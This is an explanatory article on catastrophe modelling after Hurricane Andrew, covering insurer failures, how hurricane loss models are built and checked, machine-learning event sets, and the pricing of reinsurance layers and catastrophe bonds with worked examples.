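# Catastrophe modelling after Hurricane Andrew and the pricing of risks without loss history

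## Hurricane Andrew and the failure of loss history

Catastrophe modelling uses computer simulation to estimate how much insurers could lose to rare disasters, and how often. A catastrophe model simulates many possible hurricanes, earthquakes or other disasters and computes the insured loss from each. Such models had existed for years, but most insurers began relying on them only after Hurricane Andrew, which struck the coast south of Miami on 24 August 1992, cost insurers $15.5 billion and bankrupted at least nine of them. Insurers had estimated their hurricane losses from past claims, which included nothing of that size. Modellers have since applied the method to terrorism, cyber attacks and pandemics, where the record of losses is thinner, and insurers now face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence (AI), for which they have almost no claims record.

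### Pooling, and what a hurricane does to it

An insurer can promise to rebuild a house for a small yearly premium because houses seldom burn down together. If it insures 10,000 houses worth $100,000 each, and each has an independent 1-in-500 chance of burning to the ground in a given year, it should expect 20 fires and $2 million of claims a year. The standard deviation is between four and five fires, or about $450,000, and 40 or more fires would occur in fewer than one year in 10,000.

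Now suppose that the houses never burn but all stand on one stretch of coast, with a 1-in-50 chance each year of a hurricane that destroys a tenth of the value of every house. Claims still average $2 million a year, but on average the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $100 million in the other.

Fire and hurricane losses differ in how strongly they are correlated between policies. If the loss on each of n policies has standard deviation σ, and any two policies have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average loss per policy is σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ². For fires, ρ is close to zero, so the variance shrinks as the insurer sells more policies, but for the hurricane ρ is 1 and the variance stays at σ² however many it sells. Insuring twice as many houses on the same coast would raise the loss in a hurricane year from $100 million to $200 million.

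The $2 million in the example is the average annual loss, the mean loss per year over a very long run of years, and it is the same for both sets of houses. The return period of a loss is one divided by the yearly probability of a loss at least that large, so the $100 million loss has a return period of 50 years. Such hurricanes come at irregular intervals, and the chance of twenty consecutive years without one is 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67%. Exposure means the property, people or activities that a disaster could harm, together with their values and insurance terms.

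An insurer prepares for a bad year by holding capital and buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurance usually covers a layer, the part of a loss between a lower and an upper limit. *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (Stipp, 1997), a Fortune article, gives the example of a home insurer whose reinsurers pay for disaster losses above $100 million and up to $400 million. A $250 million storm would cost that insurer $100 million. A $1 billion storm would cost it $700 million, made up of the first $100 million and the $600 million above the layer.

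The insurer faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Even an insurer that knew the yearly probability was exactly 2% could not know which year the storm would come. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, in this case doubt about whether 2% is the right figure. If the true probability is 4%, the average annual loss is $4 million and a premium based on 2% is half what it should be. Twenty years without a storm would hardly reveal the mistake, since even at 4% there is about a 44% chance of such a run.

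### Estimating hurricanes from past claims

Insurers once tracked their exposure closely. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, describe how fire insurers stuck pins in city maps to keep any single fire from reaching too many of their policies, and how they extended the practice to windstorms in the 1930s. Because the work was slow and major disasters were rare, most companies had given it up by the 1960s and 1970s. Many then relied on their own limited claims experience. To estimate the worst case, PropertyCasualty360 reports, an insurer would take an arbitrary percentage of the total value it insured and call it the probable maximum loss. Reinsurers had even less information. They asked their clients only for premiums by state and line of business, so they could not tell, for example, how many of the insured houses in Florida were near the beach.

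Karen Clark's *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986), written while she worked for the insurer Commercial Union, set out the faults of estimating catastrophe risk from past losses six years before Andrew. Catastrophes are rare, so loss data are sparse. Where people live, how they build and what repairs cost also change during the long intervals between catastrophes, and adjusting old losses for inflation does not fully account for these changes. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some estimates of the damage if the same earthquake had struck in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion.

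Both problems were acute in Florida. According to *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998), hurricanes were frequent from the late 1940s through the late 1960s and much scarcer in the 1970s and 1980s. By Verisk's count, Andrew was the first major hurricane to make landfall in the state in 17 years. Meanwhile, the value of insured property in Florida's coastal counties rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993. Claims records from those years therefore covered unusually few storms, which had struck far less property than was there by the end of the period. Clark had also foreseen that insurers competing for coastal business in quiet years might cut the part of the premium needed to pay for a catastrophe.

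Hurricane Hugo hit South Carolina in 1989 and cost insurers $4.2 billion. No earlier hurricane had cost them even $800 million. Todd Billeter, who underwrote property reinsurance in 1992, recalls in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that Hugo had alerted underwriters to what a hurricane could do. But the industry also used Hugo as a measure of the worst that Florida could expect. Clark later told Business Insurance that before Andrew people put the worst case at about $7 billion, although the first hurricane model allowed for losses of up to $60 billion. Others remember a ceiling of $10 billion. According to Stipp, most reinsurers thought they could absorb their share of such a loss, so they stopped setting upper limits on the cover they sold.

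### The storm and the estimate

Clark had left in 1987 to found Applied Insurance Research (AIR, later AIR Worldwide). Within hours of Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Gary Kerney of Property Claim Services, which compiles the American insurance industry's loss figures, told PropertyCasualty360 that insurers "thought it was impossible".

Insurers kept raising their loss estimates for months after the storm. Three weeks after it, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still put the insured damage at $7.8 billion. State Farm, the largest home insurer in the country, then expected to pay $1.5 billion, according to a wire report in the Los Angeles Times (1992). By December it expected to pay $3.4 billion, and Allstate had raised its estimate from $1.73 billion to $2.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles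 Times' *State Farm Adds $1.3 Billion to Loss Estimate* (1992). Prudential quadrupled its forecast. It explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Prudential Boosts Andrew Damage Estimate* (1992) that hurricanes had generally done damage of at most 30% to 40% to the properties it insured, while Andrew was averaging 50%. By relying on past claims, insurers had therefore misjudged the severity of damage as well as the number of storms.

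The final count of $15.5 billion made AIR's estimate about 16% too low, but still far closer than anyone else's. AIR made the estimate after the storm had happened, so it only had to judge how much damage known winds would do to buildings in south Florida. The estimate's accuracy was therefore evidence about the exposure data and damage assumptions, but it was not evidence that the model gave such storms the right annual probability, which an insurer needs to set a premium.

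### Counting the failures

Lecomte and Gahagan name nine insurers that became insolvent as a direct result of Andrew. Eight were Florida companies, each with a surplus (capital beyond what it owed) of $1.4 million to $4.4 million, and the ninth was an Oklahoma company with $24 million. The nine had about $43 million in total. The smallest, Florida Fire & Casualty, had some 11,000 policyholders when a judge ordered its liquidation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Storm Breaks Florida Insurer* (1992). Its surplus came to roughly $126 per policyholder.

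Other counts run higher. The Florida Senate's *Whether Florida's Insurance Laws are Adequate to Respond to the Next Major Hurricane* (2000) gives ten. Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites official sources for at least 11 insolvencies, and the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, for at least 16 failures during 1992 and 1993. The counts differ partly because they measure different things:

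- **Cause.** A tenth company in Lecomte and Gahagan's account survived its own hurricane claims and failed when the state's guaranty association, which pays the claims of insolvent insurers, billed it for a share of the others' losses. Churney and Ma, who give 11, write only that Andrew "contributed to" the failures. Many of the companies were ailing already: most of the original nine had lost between 9% and 68% of their surplus by the time the storm came.
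- **Period.** A count that runs to the end of 1993 takes in companies that failed long after the storm, for whatever mixture of reasons.
- **Rescue.** Some subsidiaries could not have paid their claims without money from a parent company. Most counts leave these "technical insolvencies" out.

State Farm Fire & Casualty, State Farm's national home insurer, needed the largest rescue. It paid $3.6 billion by the Florida Senate's figure (Stipp gives $4 billion) and stayed solvent only because its parent, a mutual car insurer, put in capital. Prudential put $900 million into its casualty subsidiary. The lowest published figure for Allstate's claims is $1.9 billion. According to the IPCC's *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*, even that was $500 million more than all the profit Allstate had made in Florida in 53 years.

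The failed companies left nearly 25,000 unpaid claims worth $500 million, according to National Conference of Insurance Guaranty Funds figures cited by PropertyCasualty360. Earlier accounts give $400 million, probably because claims were still coming in. Florida's guaranty association had $50 million in cash and could raise another $63 million that year from the surviving insurers. The legislature let it borrow the rest through bonds issued on its behalf by the city of Homestead, which the hurricane had flattened. The association eventually paid over $499 million, about as much as it had spent on the 98 insolvencies before Andrew combined.

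The American property insurance industry as a whole could afford the losses from Andrew, which took roughly a tenth of its capital of about $160 billion. But individual companies had unknowingly sold too many policies in the path of a single storm.

### Models without buyers

Don Friedman was simulating hurricanes for the insurer Travelers well before AIR existed, and the scholarly history *Foundation and Development of Natural Catastrophe Modeling* ranks him as arguably the field's chief pioneer. In *Insurance and the Natural Hazards*, Friedman (1972) observed that denser and more valuable property was making disasters more likely while the hazards themselves stayed the same.

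Clark's 1986 paper turned that idea into a method actuaries could use. She used weather records from 1900 to 1985 to simulate 2,000 years of hurricanes, then estimated the losses they would cause to property that existed at the time of the paper. For a hypothetical company insuring $7.2 billion of property, the average annual loss was $9 million. The company would lose more than $10 million about once in five years and more than $118 million about once in a hundred. There was an 82% chance that twenty years of its claims would include no loss above $118 million. Clark also cited researchers who thought that insured catastrophe losses could exceed $16 billion in a single year. In 1992, Andrew and Hurricane Iniki, which struck Hawaii three weeks later, caused $17.1 billion in insured losses.

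AIR soon competed with other modelling firms, including EQE International and Risk Management Solutions (RMS). They had some clients before 1992, but in Bermuda:Re+ILS's *Karen Clark*, Clark remembers having to spend months explaining why anyone should trust the models. Even companies that ran them did not really believe the numbers.

After Andrew, insurers could have kept their old methods by treating the storm as a freak event. *From Pin Maps to the World Wide Web* (Insurance Journal, 2001) recounts how they had dismissed the Alaskan earthquake of 1964 and Hurricane Camille in 1969 as random events in empty places. *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992), published three months after the storm, argued against treating Andrew the same way. Clark wrote that Andrew's winds were nearly identical to Hugo's and that the losses differed because the Miami area had almost four times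 the population of Charleston. She denied that Andrew was the "Big One". She warned that a severe storm over Long Island and New England, like the one in 1938, could cost well over $20 billion, and that insurers should expect multi-billion-dollar hurricane losses every few years. Clark had a commercial interest in selling models. She also underestimated how strong and rare Andrew was, as meteorologists later moved it from Category 4 to Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. Her point about exposure does not depend on the category, though, and the growth in coastal property supports it.

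Insurers quickly accepted catastrophe models. By early 1993, 39 of them intended to cancel or not renew 844,433 Florida policies, and Lecomte and Gahagan list new information from the models among the reasons. Eight new reinsurers opened in Bermuda with $4 billion from investors and used the models to price their cover, some using half a dozen at once. The evidence these insurers and reinsurers had seen was one roughly correct estimate of one hurricane's cost. Stipp found that reinsurers in 1997 readily admitted that nobody had yet checked the models against many years of losses, and a year later Lecomte and Gahagan still called them "unproven".

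## Building a catastrophe model step by step

A catastrophe model computes losses in a fixed order. It starts from an event set, a catalogue of simulated disasters, each with a yearly rate of occurrence. For each event, it calculates how strong the hazard would be at each insured property, how much damage that would do, and how much of the damage the insurance policy covers. CoreLogic's *Florida Hurricane Model 2017a* (2017) describes the firm's own model as having four components, and Saleh's *Catastrophe modeling for a resilient future* lists five for Moody's, which owns RMS, but both models follow the same order of calculation.

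The method replaces a short record of losses with three other kinds of information: a longer record of the hazard (for hurricanes, the tracks of Atlantic storms since the 1850s), engineering knowledge of how buildings fail, and a current list of insured property. For example, a model can use the track and winds of the hurricane that hit Miami in 1926 to estimate the damage the same storm would do to the city today.

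### The event set

An Atlantic hurricane model starts with HURDAT2, the US government's archive of storm positions and intensities. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025), a state body that reviews the hurricane models insurers use to justify their rates, counts 75 hurricane landfalls in Florida over 125 years, or 0.6 a year. Only three were Category 5 storms, Andrew among them, which gives a rate of 0.024 a year and a return period of about 42 years. A rate based on three storms is very uncertain. If such storms arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true return period runs from about 14 to 200 years. The records for individual stretches of coast are even sparser. North-east Florida had one Category 1 hurricane and two Category 2 hurricanes in the whole period, and nothing stronger.

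Modellers smooth the record rather than conclude from this that north-east Florida is safe from major hurricanes. A landfall at one point then also raises the estimated rate on the coast to either side, and modellers use their judgement to decide how far to spread the increase. The Commission requires modelled landfall rates to be consistent with the observed ones on each segment of coast and asks modellers to justify any difference.

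Next, the modeller describes a storm by where it crosses the coast, its direction and forward speed, its maximum wind or central pressure, and its radius of maximum wind, which is the distance from the centre to the ring of strongest winds. CoreLogic fits a probability distribution to the historical values of each important quantity and combines these distributions to simulate 32,582 storms. ARA, a rival firm, advertises a catalogue of 64,000 events in its *HurLoss FactSheet*. Both catalogues derive from much the same historical storms, so the larger one includes more of the possible storms between the historical ones but no more evidence about how often storms occur.

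Modellers can also generate storms in other ways. Florida's public model, which the state commissioned as an open alternative to the commercial ones, simulates thousands of years of hurricane activity. According to NOAA's *Hurricane Catastrophe Modeling*, it moves each storm forward as a Markov process, meaning the storm's next change of course and intensity depends on its present state and not on its earlier path. Emanuel and Dixon (2026), in *Volatility in Tropical Cyclone Losses*, use storms from a physics-based model to estimate American wind losses. *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (2026) takes its hurricanes from STORM, a public data set of 10,000 simulated years that researchers without their own model can download.

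Each of these approaches still requires the modeller to choose statistical distributions. In *Distribution Fits for Various Parameters in the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model*, Oxenyuk, Gulati and colleagues (2023) examined whether distributions other than those in the model would better fit the number of hurricanes per year, the radius of maximum wind and the pressure profile. Revising the storms in a model can also change its loss estimates noticeably. When Verisk, which took over AIR's models, updated its hurricane model, the estimate of average annual losses in Florida rose by 8.1%. The Commission's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025) attributes the largest single increase, 7.7%, to the revised storm record and event set. A modeller must also decide whether the long-run average still describes the present climate, a question that divided the industry in 2006.

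### Wind at each address

In a standard Commission exercise, modellers send test hurricanes due west across the coast at Miami and compute the damage to an identical $100,000 house at each of 682 points on land, three miles apart. Each house has one storey, masonry walls and no shutters, and was built in 1995. The example here uses one simulated storm on that track and one such house a few miles inland, in the ring of strongest winds north of the centre. Winds are strongest on that side because they blow in the direction the storm is travelling, so its forward speed adds to them.

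Suppose the wind in this ring blows at 150 mph, measured high enough that friction with the ground doesn't slow it. The model has to estimate the wind speed at the height of a house. An illustration in the Commission's standards multiplies the upper wind by 0.84 at the radius of maximum wind, which gives 126 mph, and by 0.74 at three times that radius and beyond. The multiplier is uncertain, and the same illustration uses a range of 0.80 to 0.95, which gives 120 to about 143 mph for this storm. Since the force of wind on a wall grows with the square of its speed, a 143 mph wind exerts about 40% more force than a 120 mph wind.

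Buildings and trees slow the wind further, and a hurricane weakens once it leaves the warm sea. Modellers estimate the roughness of the ground from satellite-based land-use maps and the rate of weakening from past storms. If together these effects reduce the sustained wind at the house to 100 mph, and the strongest gusts are 40% faster, the peak gust is 140 mph. The model records this peak gust and repeats the calculation at every other insured address. The peak gusts at all the addresses form the storm's footprint.

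A full weather simulation of tens of thousands of storms would take a great deal of computing power, so modellers use simplified equations for the shape of the wind field. In *A Physically-Motivated Stochastic Model of Tropical Cyclone Dynamic Wind Fields*, Leduc and Kleiber (2026) propose a newer shortcut that simulates changing winds from the few variables that storm track databases normally contain.

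In a demonstration by the Commission's reviewers, the radius of maximum wind contributed most to the uncertainty in losses from a Category 5 hurricane, 88.7% on their measure. A storm of that strength wrecks a narrow strip if it is compact but can cover a whole city if it is wide. For a Category 1 hurricane, the largest contribution, 37.6%, came from the parameter that governs the shape of the wind field. The reviewers used a stand-in for the damage calculation and warn that a commercial model may give quite different results.

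The calculation also requires the location of the house. CoreLogic's software looks first for the outline of the building, then the plot of land, then the street address. If the insurer hasn't supplied a street address, the program places the house at the centre of its postal zone, city or county. In a coastal county, this can move a beachfront house miles inland, where the simulated winds are weaker.

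### From wind to damage

A vulnerability function gives the share of a building's value that a given wind speed destroys. CoreLogic's model has 96 structure types, which the user can refine with details such as roof strength or window protection. Its functions are based on claims data, engineering analysis and expert opinion. The Commission also requires vulnerability functions to combine insurers' claims and engineering, supported by laboratory tests, field tests or post-storm inspections.

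Modellers therefore use past claims to estimate how much damage wind does to buildings. A single hurricane reveals little about how often hurricanes occur, but if it struck 50,000 of an insurer's houses, the insurer has 50,000 observations of what a known wind does to a known type of building. Insurers have many such observations for moderate winds but few for the most violent ones, so modellers rely on engineering and opinion for the upper end of a vulnerability function.

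Claims can also reveal errors in a model. Guy Carpenter (2024), a reinsurance broker, reports that claims from Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian showed that RMS's earlier model had underestimated how vulnerable certain occupancies were. Wind-driven rain had increased losses, and many mid- and high-rise buildings had lost cladding or suffered damage at windows and doors.

The modeller chooses how many building types to distinguish and what to assume when the insurer lacks a detail such as the age of a roof. The loss figure also depends on which kinds of damage are counted. The Commission's building standard covers damage from wind, flying debris and water that gets in through the damaged structure, but excludes flooding and storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. A loss figure from such a model may be sound and still leave out much of what a hurricane costs.

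For the house near Miami, suppose that gusts of 140 mph destroy an average of 20% of the value of such buildings, or $20,000. The damage will vary, even between neighbouring houses. If 50% of the houses suffer $4,000 of damage, 30% suffer $20,000 and 20% suffer $60,000, the average is $20,000.

### What the insurer pays

Suppose also that the policy has a deductible of $10,000, the part of any loss that the owner bears. The insurer then pays nothing on half the houses, $10,000 each on three in ten and $50,000 each on two in ten, so the average payment is $13,000. Subtracting the deductible from the average damage would give only $10,000. This is too low because owners of houses with little damage do not refund the unused part of their deductible to the insurer. Models therefore apply the policy terms to the whole distribution of damage and then take the average.

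If 10,000 identical houses stood in winds of that strength, the insurer would owe $130 million. If it had reinsurance for the layer from $100 million to $400 million, like the home insurer in Stipp's example, it would pay the first $100 million and its reinsurers the other $30 million. The mistaken calculation would have put the total at $100 million, so the reinsurers would have appeared to owe nothing.

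The contract states the policy terms, so this step involves less judgement than the others. The main exception is that the modeller has to estimate how strongly losses are correlated. When one house does better or worse than the vulnerability function predicts, houses of similar construction in the same neighbourhood tend to deviate in the same direction, perhaps because the same builder used the same nails.

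Running every storm through these steps produces an event loss table, which lists each event's yearly rate and loss. In practice, the table also includes a measure of the spread around each loss. Two competent firms can make different choices at each stage and so produce different tables for the same insurer.

### From the event table to the exceedance curve

A real table has tens of thousands of rows, but an invented one with five is enough to show the arithmetic.

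| Event | Yearly rate | Loss | Rate × loss | Combined rate of events at least this large | Yearly probability | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | $1bn | $0.10bn | 0.172 | 15.8% | 6 years |
| B | 0.04 | $5bn | $0.20bn | 0.072 | 6.9% | 14 years |
| C | 0.02 | $12bn | $0.24bn | 0.032 | 3.1% | 32 years |
| D | 0.01 | $25bn | $0.25bn | 0.012 | 1.2% | 84 years |
| E | 0.002 | $80bn | $0.16bn | 0.002 | 0.2% | 500 years |

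The average annual loss is the sum of each event's rate multiplied by its loss, which here is $0.95 billion. Insurers start from this figure when they set premiums. Event D contributes the most. Event E contributes $160 million a year, although most insurers would never see such an event in a working lifetime.

To convert rates to probabilities, modellers usually assume that events follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently at a constant average rate. If a group of events has a combined rate of λ, the chance of a year with none of them is exp(−λ), and the chance of a year with at least one is 1 − exp(−λ). Events of at least $25 billion have a combined rate of 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, so the yearly chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.012), or about 1.2%, which is one year in 84. For rare events the probability is almost equal to the rate. The difference is larger for event A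 and everything above it, which have a combined rate of 0.172 and a probability of 15.8%, because some years contain two or more events and each of those years counts only once towards the probability.

The exceedance curve plots the probabilities in the table against the losses. The probable maximum loss is the loss on this curve at a chosen return period. It is $12 billion at 50 years and $25 billion at 100 years. It is still $25 billion at 250 years because the invented table has no events between D and E. With tens of thousands of events, the steps become small and the curve looks smooth.

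### Year loss tables and the tail

The curve above describes the largest single event in a year. An insurer also needs a curve for the year's total losses, since two moderate hurricanes can reduce its capital as much as one severe one. The two curves can differ a good deal. In the example, the yearly chance of a single event that costs more than $25 billion is 0.2%, or one year in 500. The chance that the year's total exceeds $25 billion is 0.35%, or one year in 284, because event D together with any other event also costs more than that.

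Working this out by formula becomes unwieldy with a large event set, so modellers simulate it. For each simulated year, the program draws a number of events from the Poisson distribution (with a mean of 0.172 in the example) and then picks which events they are, in proportion to their rates. The result is a year loss table. A few rows might look like this, though about 84% of the years in a full run would be empty:

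| Simulated year | Events | Largest event | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | A | $1bn | $1bn |
| 3 | A, D | $25bn | $26bn |
| 4 | none | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | B, B | $5bn | $10bn |

Sorting and averaging the results of 10,000 such years gives every measure. The mean of the last column is the average annual loss. Sorting the third column from largest to smallest gives the exceedance curve for single events, and sorting the last column gives the curve for yearly totals. The 99% value at risk is the hundredth-largest yearly total, which is $25 billion in the example. The yearly total exceeds this amount in no more than 1% of years.

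Value at risk shows where the worst 1% of years begins but does not measure how bad those years are. Tail value at risk is the average yearly total over that worst 1%. In the example, about 20 of the worst 100 years would contain event E, and most of the loss in the other 80 would come from event D, so the average is about $37 billion. If event E cost $160 billion instead of $80 billion, the 99% value at risk would remain $25 billion, while the tail value at risk would rise to about $53 billion.

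Year loss tables also do not require the Poisson assumption, so a modeller can let hurricanes cluster in active seasons. An insurer can add a hurricane table to an independent earthquake table year by year to find the combined risk. The modeller can also draw a different hurricane rate for each simulated year to reflect uncertainty about the true rate.

Simulation also adds some noise. Event E should occur 20 times in 10,000 years, but it could easily occur 16 times in one run and 24 in another. Simulating a million years would remove most of this noise, but it would not correct a mistaken rate in the event table.

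### Event sets from machine learning

Event sets are slow and expensive to build. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, estimates, partly from professional experience, that a conventional one often costs at least $5 million. Modelling firms and researchers have begun to generate storms with machine learning instead. *Using Generative Models to Produce Realistic Populations of UK Windstorms* (2025) does this for European weather, and Dvořák, in *AI bude simulovat hurikány, které zatím ještě nenastaly*, reports on a Rice University project to build a database of about 10,000 artificial tropical cyclones.

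The commercial firms have so far combined machine learning with physical models. The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, which summarises a 2026 Financial Times investigation, describes the method at Fathom, a flood modeller owned by the reinsurer Swiss Re. Fathom used about 1,000 years of output from existing climate simulations to train a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. The network then generated tens of thousands of years of weather for the climate expected in 2030. A second network refined the results from a grid of 100-kilometre squares to one of 10-kilometre squares. Verisk also begins with a physics-based climate model, uses machine learning to correct its biases, and then adds local detail with generative AI.

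The firms say that generating more years costs little once the network exists. Verisk can now model extreme wind and rain together instead of one after the other, and it can link weather in different parts of the world, which matters to a reinsurer with policies on several continents. Cheaper models might also cover countries such as Bangladesh and Brazil, which the large modelling firms have skipped because the value of insured property there is low. These claims come largely from the firms selling the models. Fathom's chief scientist, Oliver Wing, warns that "you can hallucinate some absolute slop using these techniques", because a network can invent storms that break the laws of physics.

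Gao generated storms entirely with an AI weather model. He gave Nvidia's FourCastNet the state of the global atmosphere on one day and had it forecast the next ten days. He then fed the tenth day back in as the new starting point, and repeated this 1,825 times to obtain 50 years of weather. A detection program found 2,157 cyclones over North America and the nearby oceans. The run took 65 hours on a single processor and cost about $130. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 years would cost $26,000 on the same hardware, or less than $5,000 on newer chips.

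The comparison with $5 million favours the new method, because Gao's figure covers only computing, not the work of turning the output into a usable event set. He acknowledges that his simulated cyclones are weaker than real ones, and he leaves intensity correction and actuarial validation for later. The count of 2,157 also combines hurricanes with far more common mid-latitude storms. Fifty years is too short to test the part of the curve that insurers care about most, because at the historical rate Florida would see about one Category 5 landfall in that time.

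Scientists are also unsure whether these networks can produce extremes that are absent from their training data. AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines decades of observations with a physical model and understates the intensity of the strongest storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites recent evaluations, including *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, that found substantial shortcomings in forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones. In its own test on 178 tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports better results for newer models. The two in operational use improved on the leading European physics-based forecasts in several respects, and by a wider margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But the range of storm intensities they produced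 stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on other data, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a catalogue of the worst storms.

Some results do show networks going beyond their training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a network called StormGen on rainfall data that excluded Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. Given a single hour of Harvey's early rain, StormGen reconstructed the rest of the storm, including the extreme totals. Among the most severe 2% of storms in a decade of Texas rainfall, it produced close counterparts for 45%, compared with 3% for an older technique that moves recorded storms to new places. Another study started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched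 for small changes to Fiona's starting conditions that would make a weather model turn it towards the American east coast. The resulting storm had a track like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower, which generally means stronger winds.

Such experiments supply plausible storms, but an event set also needs a rate for each one. StormGen was given Harvey's first hour of rain, so its reconstruction doesn't show how often a storm like Harvey should occur. Hakim and Agrawal deliberately steered towards a disaster, so how easily they found one doesn't show how often to expect one. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) produces 7,424 alternative tracks for Hurricane Dora. Producing many versions of one real storm comes closer to giving a probability, but only for the path of a storm that has already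 formed.

Fathom's approach does yield rates, since each storm belongs to a simulated year. A sample of 50,000 years would include about ten storms with a return period of 5,000 years or more. But their intensity would depend on how the network extrapolates from the 1,000 years it was trained on. Conventional modellers also extrapolate, from a record of little more than a century, but they use a fitted distribution that a reviewer can inspect and dispute. In a neural network, the equivalent assumption is spread over millions of parameters, and a reviewer can examine it only by testing the storms the network generates.

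## Turning simulated losses into a premium

An insurer that charged only the average annual loss to cover the five events in the example would collect $0.95 billion a year. Over a very long period, this would pay all the claims. But event D would cost 26 years of premiums, and it could happen in the first year. The insurer needs capital to survive such a year, and investors expect a return for putting that capital at risk. The insurer also has to pay staff, brokers and taxes. A premium therefore has three parts: the expected loss, expenses and a charge for capital.

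The expected loss is the average annual loss on a contract, and it comes directly from the catastrophe model. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the average annual loss for all insured property worldwide at $171 billion.

### Charging for capital

The simplest formula sets the capital charge as a multiple of the standard deviation of the contract's losses. The premium before expenses is L + kσ, where L is the expected loss, σ is the standard deviation, and k is a multiple the insurer chooses, often from prices it has accepted in the past. The formula is easy to apply, but it treats each contract in isolation, so a reinsurer that already covers half of Miami would charge the same for another Miami contract as for one in Japan with the same L and σ.

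A second formula accounts for the rest of the insurer's business. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2020) gives the premium as L + y(Z′ − Z), where L is the expected loss and y is the yearly cost of each dollar of capital. Z is the capital the insurer needs without the contract, and Z′ is the capital it needs with it. The insurer sets both at a chosen tail level, such as the loss with a return period of 200 years. Dietz and Niehörster applied the formula to about five million Florida homes, assuming a 10% cost of capital and no other business to spread the risk. The expected loss was $3.8 billion and the capital charge was $7.5 billion, so the premium was about three times the expected loss.

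### Pricing a layer

Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay up to $10 billion of losses above $15 billion in the five-event example. Events A, B and C are too small to reach this layer, while D and E would each use all of it. The combined rate of D and E is 0.012 a year, so the expected loss is 0.012 × $10 billion = $120 million, or 1.2% of the limit. The standard deviation is $10 billion × √(0.012 × 0.988), or about $1.09 billion, about nine times the expected loss.

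The capital needed depends on the reinsurer's other business and how bad a year it aims to survive. A reinsurer with no other business would need the full $10 billion to survive a 1-in-100 year. If it aimed only to survive a 1-in-50 year, it would need no capital under the formula, because the layer pays about once in 84 years. A reinsurer with contracts around the world needs less than $10 billion, since it already holds capital against disasters that seldom coincide with this one. The table uses an assumed $2.5 billion of extra capital for such a reinsurer.

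| Capital charge | Charge | Premium before expenses | Share of limit | Multiple of expected loss | Premium if event E is twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of standard deviation | $218m | $338m | 3.4% | 2.8 | $375m |
| 5% on $2.5bn | $125m | $245m | 2.5% | 2.0 | $265m |
| 10% on $2.5bn | $250m | $370m | 3.7% | 3.1 | $390m |
| 5% on $10bn | $500m | $620m | 6.2% | 5.2 | $640m |
| 10% on $10bn | $1,000m | $1,120m | 11.2% | 9.3 | $1,140m |

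If expenses take 10% of the premium, the reinsurer divides these figures by 0.9, so that $370 million becomes $411 million.

The last column doubles the rate of event E from 0.002 to 0.004. The expected loss rises by 17%, to $140 million, but the premium rises by only between 2% and 11%, because most of it pays for capital and event D still accounts for most of the expected loss. The effect is much greater for the highest layers, where reinsurers depend most on the rates of the rarest events, which modellers know least about. Only event E would reach a layer of $10 billion above $30 billion, so doubling its rate would double the expected loss from $20 million to $40 million. With a loading of 20% of the standard deviation, the premium would rise from $109 million to $166 million.

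The price of a high layer also depends on few simulated years. Kirke (2026), in *Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Catastrophe Insurance Tail-Risk Pricing*, notes that only about 300 of 10,000 simulations affect the price of a layer that starts at the 97th percentile. For the layer above $15 billion, only about 120 do, so its expected loss has a sampling error of roughly 9%.

### Catastrophe bonds

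An insurer can also buy protection from investors through a catastrophe bond. The insurer, known as the sponsor, sets up a separate company that sells the bond and keeps the investors' money in safe assets such as Treasury bills. Investors receive the return on these assets plus a spread, which the sponsor pays as its premium. If a disaster meets a condition in the contract, called the trigger, some or all of the principal goes to the sponsor. Otherwise the investors get all of it back when the bond matures, usually after about three years. Since the money is set aside from the start, the sponsor doesn't have to worry that a disaster will bankrupt its reinsurer.

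At the end of February 2026, the safe assets returned 3.66% and the average spread was 5.25%, according to Artemis (2026), a trade publication. Investors would therefore earn 8.91% in a year without losses. The average expected loss was 2.35%, so they could expect to earn about 6.6% a year.

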